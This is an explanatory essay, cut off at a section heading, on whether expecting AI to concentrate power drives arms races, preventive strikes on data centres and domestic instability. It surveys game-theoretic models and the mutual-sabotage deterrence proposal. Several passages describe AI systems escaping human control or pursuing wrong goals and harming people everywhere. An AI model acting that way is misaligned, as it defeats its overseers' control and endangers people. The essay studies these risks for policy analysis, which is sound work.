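# Whether expected concentration of power through AI causes arms races and instability

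## What the claim says and what would count as evidence

Many people who study or build artificial intelligence (AI) expect it to concentrate power, giving a state, a company, a small group or an AI system itself power that others can no longer check. This has not happened yet. Researchers in security studies and AI policy increasingly ask whether the expectation itself causes harm beforehand, because those who hold it race for the technology, attack whoever is ahead, or destabilise their own country by trying to seize or resist the power they expect.

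Writers most often discuss the case of two states. Suppose China's leaders conclude that the United States will soon build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, before China does. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, writes that a state in this position may fear economic, technological and military subjugation. It could now spend heavily on its own programme. It could also hack American models, sabotage data centres or, at the extreme, fire missiles at them. Or it could propose mutual restraint, which Mazarr favours. Karl Mueller, a contributor to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, adds that Beijing might be content to let the Americans win, steal what it can and put the technology to better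 use than they do. An attack would then undermine that plan. So a government can be convinced that superintelligence is near and still choose a fairly safe response.

Recent progress is much of the reason the expectation is so common. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, written in autumn 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that many people now expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a decade, and that a few think it has already arrived. AGI is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. As recently as 2023, a survey of 2,778 experts put the chance of AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047 at only 50%. AI agents that write code are now crucial to AI engineering. Rendall and colleagues regard this as arguably the early stage of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI systems and progress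 becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. They add that superintelligence remains a theoretical possibility.

### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Someone expects AI to concentrate power.
2. Others come to share the expectation.
3. They fear permanent subordination.
4. They race, attack, or seize or resist power at home.

The claim depends heavily on what exactly people expect. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it wants, even against resistance. Extreme concentration, by their definition, requires that AI enables a few actors to gain power, that they use it to disempower a majority of people, and that the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Someone who expects only that one AI company will become very rich does not have the expectation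 the claim is about.

Between states, the fear is that one will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Mueller lists what enthusiasts think AGI could provide: offensive power no other state can withstand, defences that can stop a nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating an adversary's politics. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same volume, thinks nuclear weapons rule out most of the benefit of such an advantage, because even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed one. He sees no reliable way for AGI to remove the victim's ability to retaliate.

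It is uncertain how widely this expectation is held. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a Washington strategy based on the idea that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage. In Mazarr's account, by contrast, American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Rendall and colleagues suspect that many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

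A race could start even if only one country believes that the winner in AI will rule permanently. If the United States builds up because it believes this, China may match the build-up for its own reasons, without sharing the belief. If both countries believed it, the race would be more intense and probably harder to stop.

The fear depends mostly on the rival's lead being permanent. A state can try to close a temporary lead, but a permanent one makes the present look like the last chance to act, especially because the future winner cannot credibly promise now to hold back later (theorists call this the commitment problem). An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, follows this reasoning to the conclusion that states would race even with a high probability of catastrophe, because they would regard certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty as worse. That conclusion holds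 only if defeat is certain and the winner takes everything. Running a high risk of catastrophe is much harder to justify if the loser has a decent chance of catching up or a nuclear deterrent that still works.

According to Mueller's chapter, war requires two further conditions. The competition must give leaders a motive to use force, whether insecurity, hubris or confusion, and deterrence must then fail, so that they judge force a good idea despite the risks. Racing requires much less, because a government can expand its AI programme without deciding that it could survive a war. Evidence of racing is therefore weak evidence that anyone is close to attacking.

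### Belief and fact

Concentrated power causes harm if a government with an automated army no longer needs its soldiers' consent. The expectation of concentrated power can also cause harm, for example if another government bombs a data centre to prevent that outcome, whether or not it would ever have happened. AI can also cause instability without either. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated warfare leaves leaders less time to decide in a crisis, which would be true even if nobody thought AI could make anyone dominant.

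Policy writing often treats these effects as one, but some of it separates them. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, listed as separate problems sudden "wonder weapons," a shift in the balance of power, and the instability that might arise while nations and corporations race for dominance. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, worry about an all-out race "driven by expectations" of an overwhelming and enduring first-mover advantage, so in their account the belief itself starts the race.

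A false expectation can have these same effects. Even if Fearon is right that AGI cannot disarm a nuclear power, leaders who believe it can may still act on that belief. Mueller argues that for deterrence, the actual rate of progress matters less than what decision-makers believe about it. Such an error can lead to war, as it did in Iraq in 2003. American leaders justified the invasion largely by Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction, but searchers afterwards found neither a large chemical or biological arsenal nor a substantial nuclear programme.

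The war did not make the belief about Iraq true, but some beliefs, called self-fulfilling prophecies, do cause themselves to come true. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports on essays from a Cambridge University project whose contributors fear that the phrase "AI arms race" is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can help bring about the race it describes.

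Believing that we are in a race is different from believing that the winner will rule permanently. The first belief can become true because enough people act on it, but the second depends mostly on what the technology can do. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) made a similar distinction when it assessed the risks of the race narrative alongside those of an actual race. Evidence that race talk is spreading in Washington therefore does not show that officials there expect a decisive strategic advantage, since they may only want American firms to sell more software than Chinese ones.

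### States, companies and domestic politics

The chain can run between states, between companies, or inside a single state. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one between the two superpowers and one between about five companies, perhaps as few as two. Companies, like states, can fear a rival's monopoly, and such a fear helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. A company that expects a competitor to control AGI can hire faster, raise more money or skip safety tests, but unlike a state, it normally has no military force.

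Within a country, citizens, officials and political opponents have reason to fear a concentration of power. Rulers have always needed generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could turn on them. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could do much of these people's work, freeing rulers from depending on them. Someone who expects this might try to seize control of the systems early, or resist a government that seems to be doing so. The expectation would then destabilize the country before AI had replaced any generals or officials.

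Fear at one level can increase fear at another. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard to stay ahead, partly because superintelligence in the wrong hands could sustain totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues answer that an American monopoly could also empower dictators inside America. Evidence about one level is harder to apply to another. When a company rushes out a model, we learn how it responds to competitors, but very little about whether a president would order a strike on a foreign data centre.

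### Arms races and first strikes

An arms race is a build-up in which each side builds because the other does. Several writers object to calling AI competition an arms race. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) calls the phrase inaccurate because only a minority of the capabilities that states pursue are entirely military, and because weapons, unlike AI, do not raise productivity once built. An article in Lawfare objects that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. However, America's AI Action Plan, the federal government's strategy, compares the contest to the space race.

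Both objections weaken the metaphor more than the causal claim. Two states could drive up each other's spending on a technology even if it is largely civilian and has no finish line. The causal claim depends on whether each would do less if the other did less. That is hard to observe, and *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) leaves open whether the current military build-up is a real arms race or ordinary modernisation.

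A security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, even if neither wants conquest. If the United States builds a huge computing cluster only to avoid falling behind, Chinese planners still have to consider what else the cluster could do. Rendall and colleagues think the mere possibility that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world is enough to create an intense security dilemma.

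A state attacks preemptively when it believes an enemy is about to strike, as Israel did against Egypt in 1967. It attacks preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, as Israel did when it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Writers on AI often confuse the two. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that rivals deter one another by sabotaging any bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this sabotage preventive, but Mazarr switches between "preventive" and "preemptive" when discussing the same proposal. The difference matters because a preemptive attack requires signs that an enemy is about to strike, whereas a preventive attack requires only a forecast. The expectation that AI will concentrate power supplies such a forecast, so preventive attacks are the danger to look for.

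### How to tell whether the expectation is the cause

States and companies would compete over AI even if nobody expected the competition to end in domination. The most obvious reasons are profit and ordinary military rivalry, since armed forces want better drones and better targeting whatever they think of superintelligence. Prestige is another motive, and the Action Plan's appeal to the space race sounds much like it. To show that the expectation of domination caused some behaviour, one has to show that these other motives would not have produced it, or would have produced less of it.

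A cause has to come before its effect, so timing is a first check on the claim. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* reports that by 2018 people were already using the rhetoric of a race and China had announced its ambition to lead the world in AI. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* records that in 2022 the Chinese government required state organisations to use computers made in China. Estimates of the time until AGI have fallen sharply only in recent years, so the belief that AGI is close can hardly have started the contest, though it may have sped it up.

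Stated motives are better evidence when the speaker had no audience to persuade. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. The Wire China describes AI companies invoking the same threat to ask for energy infrastructure and lighter rules. Such statements may be sincere, but they also serve the speakers' interests. The fear may even be a result of the race rather than its cause, if companies that already want to move fast spread it as a justification. Rendall and colleagues think some promoters of the race story believe it and others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose. Private emails, minutes and internal memos can help to tell them apart because their writers have less to gain from raising alarm, though people do write memos to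 persuade their colleagues.

The strongest evidence would be behaviour that changes when the belief changes while other motives stay the same. If a government came to see AI progress as gradual and then relaxed its programme, despite facing the same potential profits and the same military rival, the belief would look like a real cause. Comparing actors who hold the belief with actors who do not is a rougher version of this test, and the present evidence from it counts against the strong form of the claim. Mazarr observes breakneck AI investment in both the United States and China, though neither seems to him to expect a sudden and decisive shift of power, so heavy investment evidently does not require that fear.

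American conduct also fits the fear poorly. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls on advanced chips, even allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. A government convinced that whoever reaches AGI first will rule permanently would be unlikely to let its rival buy the hardware. Profit explains the sales much better. But the sales are weak evidence about what the same government would do if it became convinced, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the belief that there is a race spreads.

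## Why an expected shift of power can lead to war or to a race

Game theorists have built simple mathematical models of how two governments can end up in a war or a race that leaves both worse off. We can use such a model to work out what a sensible leader with a certain belief would do, how strong the belief would have to be to lead to war or a race, and what else would have to be true. We can't use it to find out whether any leader holds that belief.

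### The commitment problem

War is costly, so two governments that roughly agree on how a war would end should prefer to settle on similar terms without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they may fail to do so. First, each government has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about it. Second, even if they find a deal both prefer to war, they may not trust each other to keep it, because no higher authority enforces deals between states. This second reason, called the commitment problem, can cause a war even between governments that fully know each other's strength and resolve.

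To explain preventive war, Fearon imagines a rising state and a declining state that divide something valuable, period after period, without end. In each period the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state gives in or fights. The rising state's chance of winning a war is p₁ now and a higher p₂ from the next period on. Once it is stronger it will demand more. It cannot credibly promise otherwise, so the most it can offer is everything there is to divide today. The declining state does better by attacking at once if

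δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here c is the harm war would do to the declining state, and δ, between 0 and 1, is how much that state values the next period relative to this one. Roughly, it attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power and the harm from war is small enough.

The declining state attacks because it fears having to accept a worse peace later, not because it expects an invasion. A state can come to have this fear more easily than talk of world conquest suggests. A Chinese government would only have to believe that, once Washington had superintelligence, China would have to give way in every dispute, even if it did not expect the United States to occupy China.

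Fearon's model also includes ways to avoid war. The rising state can limit or give away the sources of its new strength, which may be worth doing if it averts an attack. American sales of AI chips to China could have that effect, though Washington almost certainly allowed them for other reasons. If the declining state could commit itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms, its bargaining position would not collapse and it would have no need to attack now. A nuclear arsenal that survives the rival's breakthrough comes close to such a commitment.

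Fearon doubts that preventive motives are often enough on their own to cause a war. German leaders in 1914 feared Russia's growing power, but he thinks this fear mainly made them more willing to risk a war that also had other causes.

### A worked example

Suppose that states A and B share something worth 1 per period for ten periods. If A attacks now, it has an even chance of winning all of it, and A loses 1 from the fighting whichever side wins. Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to A.

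Now suppose A is certain that B will have decisive AI after the first period and will take everything from then on. B can offer A at most the entire good in period one, so peace is worth at most 1 to A, and A attacks. Both would do better by splitting the good evenly for all ten periods, which would give each of them 5 and avoid the losses of a war. But B cannot convince A that it would keep sharing once it has decisive AI.

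Few leaders would be certain. Say that A puts the probability of the shift at q and expects to keep half of the good in the nine later periods if the shift does not come. Peace is then worth up to

1 + 4.5(1 − q)

which is 5.5 if A thinks the shift impossible and 1 if A thinks it certain. A attacks when this falls below 4, which happens when q is greater than one third.

A's decision depends on how likely its leaders think B is to get decisive AI, even if they are wrong. If the true probability is 5 percent but they believe it is 50, they attack, although peace is worth about 5.3 to A and war is worth 4. By the same logic, leaders who don't believe B will get decisive AI don't have this reason to attack, whether or not they are right. Rendall and colleagues think that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence may underestimate the danger of AI escaping human control, but that their complacency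 may also make preventive war less likely.

A's leaders become willing to attack only once they think the shift is likely enough. Their estimate of its probability could rise from near zero to 30 percent without making them any more inclined to attack, and a further rise to 35 percent would then lead them to do so. The expectation could therefore spread through a government for years with no visible effect on its willingness to use force. Nobody has yet bombed a data centre to stop superintelligence, but that is weak evidence of what governments would do if they held the belief somewhat more strongly.

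The cost of war determines where the threshold lies:

| Cost of war to A | Value of attacking | A attacks if it puts the chance of the shift above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 33% |
| 2 | 3 | 56% |
| 3 | 2 | 78% |
| 4 | 1 | never |

If war lowers A's payoff by 4, A does at least as well by keeping the peace, even if it is certain to lose everything after the first period. A nuclear war would lower it far more. So anyone who expects the shift and still wants to attack must also believe that the attack can stay limited. This is why proposals to stop a rival's AI project usually involve sabotage rather than open war.

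What A expects after the shift matters just as much. If B's lead lasted only three periods and A then got its half back, peace would be worth 4, no worse than war, even if the shift were certain. The same is true if B's lead is permanent but A keeps a third of the good in every later period. A leader who expects AI to give a rival a large but temporary or incomplete advantage may have no reason to attack.

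A might also doubt that B would abuse its position. If A sees a 60 percent chance that B gets decisive AI, but only a 50 percent chance that B would then take everything, A's chance of losing everything is 30 percent, just under the threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on whether the United States could credibly promise not to "trample" its adversaries after gaining a decisive advantage, makes a similar argument. If the adversaries are very confident that the United States would gain the advantage and would want to use it against them, reassuring them may take technical breakthroughs and a great deal of diplomacy. If they are unsure, which the paper describes as more realistic, the United States only has to keep their fear below the level at which they would attack.

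### How large and how fast the shift must be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out a general condition for this kind of breakdown. He starts from what each state could expect to secure by fighting. Subtract both amounts from everything there is to divide, and the remainder is the surplus that the two save by keeping the peace. War follows if what the rising state could secure by force grows by more than this surplus within a single period. With M₁ and M₂ for what the rising and declining states could secure, and V for the total value of the good now and in future, the condition is

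δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > V − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

If both states care enough about the future, they fight a preventive war when the rising state's chance of victory jumps by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the good that fighting destroys. If fighting destroys a fifth of the good, the jump must exceed 25 percentage points. If it destroys half, the jump must exceed 100 points, which is impossible.

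The speed of the shift matters because the rising state can compensate its rival along the way if each step is small. If fighting destroys a fifth of the good, a sudden rise of 40 points would lead to war, but the same rise spread evenly over ten periods would never meet the condition for war. An intelligence explosion would be a sudden shift. Someone who expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has much less reason to attack, even if they think it will eventually matter enormously.

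Powell shows that a first-strike advantage creates the same problem. Suppose a state has a much better chance of winning if it attacks first than if its rival does. Waiting gives the rival the opportunity to strike first, which is itself a shift of power. Peace becomes impossible only if the gap between the two chances of winning exceeds the same threshold, d/(1 − d). So a crisis in which both sides fear a sudden cyberattack could be dangerous even if nobody expects superintelligence.

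Writers on AI have mostly applied this theory unchanged. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Formal models built specifically for AI have mostly been about racing. A state that cannot trust its rival with decisive AI may try to get it first rather than attack, but this may only postpone the decision about whether to attack. Powell points out that a state can come to prefer war if arming forever to deter a rival would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

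### What a bigger prize does to safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no safety) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety level, builds the AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

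A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The expectation of concentrated power enters the model through e, because a team that expected the winner to rule over everyone else permanently would have a high e even if it bore its rivals no ill will.

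Take the case in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth e times the safety level, because a rival's AI might also have failed. On the other side, the team accepts a slightly higher chance of disaster if it wins, which happens one time in n if there are n teams. Gain and loss balance when

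safety = μ / (e × n)

and the teams choose complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. With two teams and both μ and e at 1, each chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If e falls to 0.5, both choose complete safety and the danger disappears.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1, meaning that a team gains as much by dropping all precautions as the most capable team has over the least capable:

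| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The direction of the changes is informative, though the percentages are not forecasts. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. Adding teams usually increases it, but not when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. A higher μ reduces the danger because a team then gains less by skimping on safety.

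Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. If capabilities are public, the leading team can see how far ahead it is and takes only as many precautions as its lead allows, so it can be careful if its nearest rival is far behind but not if the two are level. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* studies the same three states of knowledge in a later model and also examines how decisive the race is, meaning how much a team gains from a small lead in performance.

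### A prisoner's dilemma between two countries

The teams in that model choose how careful to be, but not whether to race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) therefore modelled the decision to speed up in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, which takes resources away from reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives W and the other receives L. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, each country's payoff falls by c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

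Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of (0.5 − x)(W − L). If this gain is larger than c, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does best to accelerate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the gain is smaller than c, they face a coordination game, in which each prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. Both holding back and both accelerating are then stable outcomes.

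Suppose that W is 10, c is 1.5, and a country that holds back alone has a one-in-four chance of winning. The two countries behave very differently depending on what they expect the loser to get:

| What the loser gets | Gain from accelerating alone, before the cost | What each country does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | accelerates whatever the other does |
| 6 | 1 | holds back if it is more than 67% sure the other will |
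| 8 | 0.5 | holds back if it is more than 33% sure the other will |

In the first row, both accelerate and end up with 4.5 each, when they could have had 6. The technology, its dangers and the winner's reward are the same in every row. A country that comes to believe the loser will have to submit to the winner moves up the table, so it puts in more effort and gives up more safety.

Expecting a rival to accelerate can also be enough to start a race. Both countries face the risk of catastrophe as soon as either accelerates, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate can't reduce that risk by going slowly and would only lower its chance of winning. In the second and third rows, two governments that would both prefer a slower pace could each accelerate because they expected the other to.

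Abraham and colleagues then extend the race to many rounds, and AGI may arrive in any of them. Until it does, the countries earn ordinary returns on AI. If these returns are better when both hold back, and AGI is unlikely to come soon, each country can keep to the slower pace and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat deters less as AGI gets closer, because the game may end before either country can carry it out. Shorter timelines could therefore set off a race even if the countries value winning the same as before.

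Rivals can race to deploy AGI even when each expects that winning would leave it worse off. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which deploying first has a negative expected payoff, once the risk of ruin is counted, but deploying second is even worse, so both players race. Preemption here means deploying before the rival does, not attacking it. The paper uses this to explain why the United States and China are accelerating when economic theory would predict that they wait until they know more. Ordinary commercial returns would also explain the acceleration. The paper also predicts that voluntary pauses will fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged.

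A larger shared danger can change the payoffs. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyses a series of games and finds that cooperation could become possible once he adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Similarly, in Abraham and colleagues' model, a higher c turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

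### The trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that restraint is already the best outcome for both states when they are informed. The title refers to proposals for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They accept what anyone arguing for a race has to assume, which is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They then ask what else follows from these assumptions.

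Katzke and Futerman argue that the advantage would be decisive only if progress were sudden, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or interfere with it. The new system would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. A rival that understood this would regard the project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories, gambling that a limited strike would not lead to nuclear war. They call such a strike preemptive, but it is a preventive attack of the kind in Fearon's model.

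They see no good way for the leading state to avoid this danger. The rival might not realise what is coming, but then it would not be racing, and the leader would have no reason to hurry. The leader might try to keep its project secret, but the enormous data centres and large staff it needs would be hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off attacking because it thinks it can still win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time for safety. If the rival can steal the system by spying, the leader loses its advantage, and if it cannot, it is more tempted to attack.

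The remaining dangers come after the race. A system able to overpower any army would be especially dangerous to lose control of, and sudden progress would leave little time to learn how to control it. If people did manage to control it, the few in charge would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. That would make a coup much easier, so an American government that raced to protect democracy from China could itself end democracy in the United States.

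Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their example, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps these last two payoffs, but only this order fits their definition.) A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability t expects 10t from holding back and 1 + t from racing. With these payoffs, even a very suspicious government should hold back, as long as it thinks t is above one ninth.

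The conclusion depends almost entirely on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If a state valued winning alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50 percent sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself, and above 10 the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma again. Katzke and Futerman choose a low number because they expect the winner to face war, loss of control or tyranny. Someone like Aschenbrenner, who wants America to win and thinks it could use the victory well, would presumably choose a much higher one. Most of the disagreement about whether to race is about this number, which game theory cannot settle.

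Another illustration in the same paper is less reassuring. In it, an American government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that if it does not build, there is a 20 percent chance that China will. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build. The required trust is much lower in the table because the illustration leaves out war and the danger to democracy. But a government that worries mainly about losing control and losing to China would still need the higher level of trust.

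*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, also on LessWrong, disputes the popular argument that everyone would like to stop but nobody can. If the race is instead a trust dilemma, the two governments should be able to escape it by talking. Fearon made this point about war in 1995, calling it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome if coordination were their only problem. So if governments openly discussed the dangers and still raced, they would probably not see the payoffs as Katzke and Futerman do.

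Katzke and Futerman propose an agreement with inspections to make trust possible. States often reject arms control because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would also expose military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is an easier case than most, since the necessary data centres are visible from outside and a state could keep its ordinary military computing elsewhere. Imperfect inspections could also be enough, because neither side gains by cheating unless it expects the other to cheat. They admit that such an agreement would be harder to achieve if developers could spread training across many sites or needed far less computing power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose theory of inspections Katzke and Futerman use, are more pessimistic about AI in general. In their chapter for Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its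 civilian and military uses are so hard to tell apart.

### Divided states, hidden leads and losers who keep something

All these models treat a state as a single person. Powell notes that rival factions at home, unable to trust each other over how to divide the country's resources, can cause an international war that a united country would have avoided. With superintelligence, the interests of a country and its leaders could differ greatly. A president or the head of an AI company might gain enormously from a victory that cost everyone else their freedom. The value of 2 that Katzke and Futerman assign to winning alone may be right for the citizens but far too low for the person who decides. Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, writes that racing for godlike powers would make little sense because nobody could safely trust even their own government with them. That is a good reason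 for citizens to oppose a race, but it may not stop a leader who expects to hold the powers personally.

The worked example also assumes that A knows when the shift will come, if it comes at all. Attacking now is worth 4, and taking its half for one period and then attacking is also worth 4 (0.5 + 3.5). Since A might learn in the meantime that the danger has passed, it should wait until the last safe moment. But nobody can be sure when a rival's AI programme will make its breakthrough, and a government that fears waiting too long may attack too early.

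Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, and that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable because states would misjudge one another less. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities increases the danger, but they were considering a different danger. Openness may prevent a war that begins with a false alarm, and at the same time show two developers that they are level and that either would fall behind by being careful. Better information also does not always prevent war. In Powell's account of the 1930s, Britain moved towards war as it became more certain that it could not satisfy Hitler.

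The assumption that the winner takes everything is probably the most doubtful. Fearon expects nuclear deterrents to survive AGI, partly because nobody could test a disarming strike beforehand. Such a deterrent keeps even North Korea, which has 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy, quite secure against invasion. Nuclear powers could still fight, since each might gamble that the other would back down first. But if the loser of the AI race stays independent, it keeps much more than nothing, and in the worked example keeping a third was enough to remove the reason to attack.

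The loser might even end up better off than the winner. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a country could benefit from its rival's efforts, and Mueller similarly suggests that Beijing might let the Americans win and steal what it can. If copying a finished system were cheap enough, L would be larger than W. Each country would then hold back regardless of what the other did, hoping that its rival would build the system first.

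## Whether a state would attack a rival's AI programme

In the models, a government attacks if it thinks a permanent shift of power is likely enough and expects the attack to stay limited. Strategists writing about the United States and China disagree about whether either government could face those conditions. Some expect each country to sabotage the other's AI projects rather than let the other gain sole control of superintelligence, and they hope the threat of sabotage would stop both from trying. Others think an attack is unlikely or would achieve little. Both groups reason mostly from what governments want and can do, and partly from nuclear history. Such reasoning can show what would make an attack attractive, but not how often leaders would carry one out.

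### From a bid for monopoly to sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known case that states would attack a rival's AI programme. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running the AI data company Scale AI.

They describe two levels of power that superintelligence could give its owner. At the lower level, which they call "subnuclear dominance," the owner could subdue other countries without disabling their nuclear deterrents, for example with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's infrastructure. At the higher level, a "strategic monopoly," the owner could also neutralise the deterrents, perhaps by finding every missile submarine or shooting down every missile. Other countries would then be at the owner's mercy, much as the Aztecs were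 at the mercy of the conquistadors.

Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working around the clock, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. A government that saw its rival start doing this would have little time to catch up.

A state would have two reasons to fear a rival's AI programme. The rival could use its AI to dominate everyone else, or it could lose control of the AI, which could then kill people everywhere, including in countries that had no part in building it. So even a Chinese government that fully trusted American intentions could want to stop an American project, because the Americans might lose control of it.

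Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect governments to act before a rival's project is finished. A government would start with spying, then try covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks if sabotage was not enough. It could later launch missiles at data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary. In the worst case, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps are relatively cheap and hard to trace, so a government could take them without deciding to go to war.

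The developer could do little to protect itself. Current defences cannot protect an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers or disloyal employees could still do damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues apply this reasoning to a proposal from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for an American crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They think the proposal assumes that China would wait passively to take orders from the winner. They expect trouble even if the programme falls short. In one of their scenarios, the United States pulls ahead but never reaches superintelligence, and the balance of power barely changes. Beijing still treats the attempt as a severe escalation because of what it expected the programme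 to achieve.

### How the threat could keep the peace

If both governments foresee this, neither should make an open bid for monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after being hit first. They think the United States and China are already in this position, and that MAIM needs no treaty, only a shared understanding of the situation.

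In this account, the expectation of concentrated power is stabilising. Each government fears domination and so has a motive to sabotage a rival's bid for monopoly. Because each knows the other has this motive, neither makes the bid. Superintelligence would arrive later, and developers would be less likely to lose control of it in a rush to finish first.

Nuclear deterrence had to be maintained deliberately. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly want governments to agree not to fortify data centres, to make clear how they would escalate, and to build the centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections, so that no state attacks a centre that only runs chatbots. AI systems might do the inspecting,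 since they could report whether a site follows the rules without leaking its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and rivals might eventually share off-switches.

However, the comparison with nuclear weapons is weak. A country that starts a nuclear war can lose its cities, but one whose bid for an AI monopoly is sabotaged may lose only some hardware and time, and might be hardly worse off than if it had never tried. A government must also order sabotage before superintelligence exists, on the basis of a forecast, whereas nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see.

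### Attacking a nuclear power

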